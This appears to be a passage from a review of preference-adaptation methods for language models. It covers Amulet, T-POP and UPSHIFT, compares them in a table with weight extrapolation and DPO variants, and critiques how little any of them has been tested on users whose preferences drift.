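The tests of Amulet covered four models, four sets of questions and four preferences: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting. A reward model gave Amulet the highest score in 75 per cent of the 64 combinations. Amulet helped Llama 3.1 8B the most. That model's average score for creative answers was 0.33 with no preference stated, 0.34 with the preference in the prompt and 0.56 with Amulet. Qwen2 7B, though, scored 0.30 for verbose answers with Amulet, slightly below its 0.31 with no preference stated.

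The paper presents Amulet as a response to changing preferences, but the preference stayed the same throughout each test. Switching preferences should be easy, since the user only has to change the prompt and the next token can reflect it. The preference can also change in any direction that the model understands from a description. However, Amulet can't detect that the prompt is out of date. If a user who once asked for concise answers now wants more detail, Amulet will keep amplifying the old request until someone rewrites it.

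### Learning a reward from the user's choices

Some users can't describe what they want but can recognise it when they see it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, show such users two answers to each question and learn from the choices they make. The language model's weights stay fixed. A small neural network learns to predict how much the user will like a piece of text, and its prediction influences which token comes next:

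score = probability of the token + weight × predicted reward

Suppose the model gives "therefore" a probability of 0.5 and "so" a probability of 0.3, and the small network predicts rewards of 0.1 and 0.4 for the resulting text. With a weight of 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.7, and the answer continues with "so" because it scores higher.

T-POP builds the two answers side by side. For one, it always picks the token with the highest score. For the other, it first adds a bonus to the scores of tokens whose reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the answers provides new information. Methods that balance learning and performance this way, using only comparisons, are called *duelling bandits*. After each choice, T-POP retrains the small network on all the user's choices so far.

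GPT-4o played the user and also judged the answers. Reward scores rose sharply over the first 20 choices and peaked after 40 to 60. On average, the judge preferred T-POP's answers to the original model's in 94.2 per cent of comparisons. The win rate was lower, between 69 and 79 per cent, for concise answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On that task, simply asking for concise answers in the prompt had a higher win rate than T-POP for all three models.

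Reward scores were highest when the learned reward had a weight of 1, and lower at weights of 2 and 5. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward outweighing the model's tendency to produce coherent text.

The preference never changed during these experiments, and Qu and colleagues leave long-term shifts to future work. T-POP would probably be slow to follow such shifts because it gives every past choice equal weight. A user who made 40 choices in favour of short answers and then wanted long ones might need about 40 opposite choices just to cancel the first set. T-POP could discount older choices the way NS-DPO discounts older preference pairs, though nobody appears to have tried this. Once the learning phase ends, T-POP also freezes the reward network and stops showing the second answer, so it would miss any later change.

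### A direction taken from past conversations

Of these methods, *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to checkpoint extrapolation. It subtracts an earlier state from a later one and adds the difference to the model, but the states come from a user's conversations rather than from training. *UPSHIFT* starts from the observation that people often ask an assistant to revise its first answer. One request to "show the derivation" may concern only that task, but if a user keeps asking for the same sort of change, it probably reflects a lasting preference.

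For each past conversation, UPSHIFT records the model's hidden states while it produces the first answer and again while it produces a revised one. It subtracts the first set from the second and averages the differences over all the user's conversations. When the user asks something new, the method adds a small multiple of this average to the hidden states at one layer. This technique, called *activation steering*, needs no training, and the new prompt doesn't have to include any of the old conversations.

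Wang and colleagues built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles. Each had 60 conversations with Qwen3 8B and another 60 with Qwen3 32B. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then judged answers on ten new topics from each user's point of view. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. With the best settings, steering raised the average rating from 1,364 to 1,605 for the smaller model and from 1,342 to 1,592 for the larger one. By the standard Elo formula, gaps of that size mean the steered answer should beat the unsteered one about 80 per cent of the time.

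In the first of two control experiments on the source of the gain, the judge compared answers steered forwards along a user's direction with answers steered backwards. The forward answers scored about 240 points higher for the smaller model and 282 higher for the larger, so it matters which way the answers are steered.

In the second control, Wang and colleagues steered the model with other users' directions. A user's own direction was better by only 32 to 105 rating points, a win rate of 55 to 65 per cent. The ratings come from different sets of comparisons, and this control covered five users. Still, the much smaller gap suggests that a large part of UPSHIFT's benefit comes from changes that most of the users wanted, such as the general improvement that follows any request for a revision.

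UPSHIFT was not tested on users whose preferences change. Its average gives all conversations equal weight, so old ones would slow its adaptation, as old choices do for T-POP. If a user had 60 conversations with one preference and then 20 with exactly the opposite one, the average would still point in the old direction, at half its original strength. Recomputing it from recent conversations would take little compute because the method involves no training.

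A developer could also use these averages to look for drift, though this use of UPSHIFT is untested. A low cosine similarity between the direction from a user's last ten conversations and the direction from earlier ones could mean that the user had changed, or only that the recent topics were different. Comparing several users' directions over the same period might help distinguish the two.

Wang and colleagues point out that a single direction can't represent a preference that depends on the situation. The developer also needs access to the model's internal states and may have to recalculate every user's direction after updating the model.

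### The methods side by side

The following table compares what these methods and extrapolation require and can do. Several entries on reversal and forgetting are inferred from how the method works, not from experiments.

| Method | Feedback needed | Computation | Delay after a change | New direction | Reversal | Forgetting | Evidence under drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight extrapolation (ExPO) | None for the direction; scored answers to choose α | Short search; no extra cost per answer | A new search | No | Only along the existing line, by lowering λ | Can increase the alignment tax | None |
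| Probability extrapolation (DeRa) | None for the mixture; scored answers to choose λ | Two models run for every token | None once λ is set | No | Only along the existing line, by lowering λ | Original models stay intact | None |
| NS-DPO | Dated preference pairs | A training run | Time to collect new pairs and train | Yes | Yes, as old pairs lose weight | Deliberate | Simulated only |
| COPR and LifeAlign | Preference data for each new task | A training run per task | Time to collect data and train | Yes | Protection of old preferences may slow it | Limited by design | Sequences of tasks, not real drift |
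| SDPO | Users' replies | Frequent small training updates | Tens to hundreds of replies in simulations | Yes | Yes, if users say what is wrong | Little with compatible preferences | Simulated only |
| TPMM-DPO | New preference pairs each round | Repeated training and merging | At least one round | Yes | Older checkpoints may slow it | Older checkpoints may reduce it | None |
| Amulet | A written preference | One model run twice for every token | None once the user states it | Yes, if a prompt can describe it | Yes, with a new prompt | None in the weights | None |
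| T-POP | Choices between two answers | Two answers per question while learning; a small network to train | About 20 to 60 choices for a new user | Yes | Old choices slow it | Keeps all past choices | None |
| UPSHIFT | Conversations with revisions | One vector added during each answer | Time to collect new conversations | Yes | Yes, with a new average or a changed sign | None in the weights | None |

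No method in the table has evidence from real people whose preferences changed during the test. NS-DPO and SDPO come closest, because their experiments at least changed the preference and measured the result.

Extrapolation needs the least new information. The other methods need a sentence, a choice or a complaint from the user, but they can learn directions that the checkpoints don't contain.

Few studies compare these methods directly. None of the experiments on NS-DPO, SDPO, TPMM-DPO, Amulet, T-POP or UPSHIFT uses ExPO or DeRa as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues discuss both in their paper on Amulet, but class them with methods that train a small helper model to guide a large one. ExPO, however, uses no helper model.

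T-POP and Amulet are the only two methods in the table that are compared with each other. Averaged over four preferences and four sets of questions, T-POP's reward score was higher on all three models: 0.50 versus 0.42 for Mistral 7B, 0.52 versus 0.41 for Qwen2 7B, and 0.54 versus 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. Amulet scored higher for creative answers from the Llama model.

This comparison is somewhat indirect. All 48 of Amulet's scores in the T-POP paper match those in the Amulet paper to the second decimal place, so Qu and colleagues probably copied them instead of running Amulet again. Small differences in how the two teams generated and scored answers could therefore affect the result. The methods also received different information. Amulet had a short description of the preference, while T-POP had dozens of choices from a simulated user who knew it. T-POP may have scored higher only because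 it had more feedback.

The remaining results can't be ranked against one another because they come from different models, users and judges. SDPO's win rate of 95 per cent after 200 interactions comes from summaries of Reddit posts judged by Qwen3 8B, while T-POP's average of 94.2 per cent comes from general questions judged by GPT-4o. UPSHIFT's 80 per cent is converted from Elo ratings on another set of topics.

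A fair comparison would give every method the same user, the same change and the same amount of feedback, then count how many replies each needs before the user is satisfied again. Kleine Buening and colleagues' reversal after 250 interactions would be a good starting point. Researchers could save two checkpoints during the first phase, then continue training one group of models with SDPO and adjust only λ in another, using the same replies for both. They could then repeat the test with a change that lies off the line through the two checkpoints, and with a user who later returns to the original preference.

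Adjusting λ might adapt the model in the fewest replies when the user only wants longer answers again or returns to an old preference. SDPO should do better when the change lies off the line through the checkpoints.
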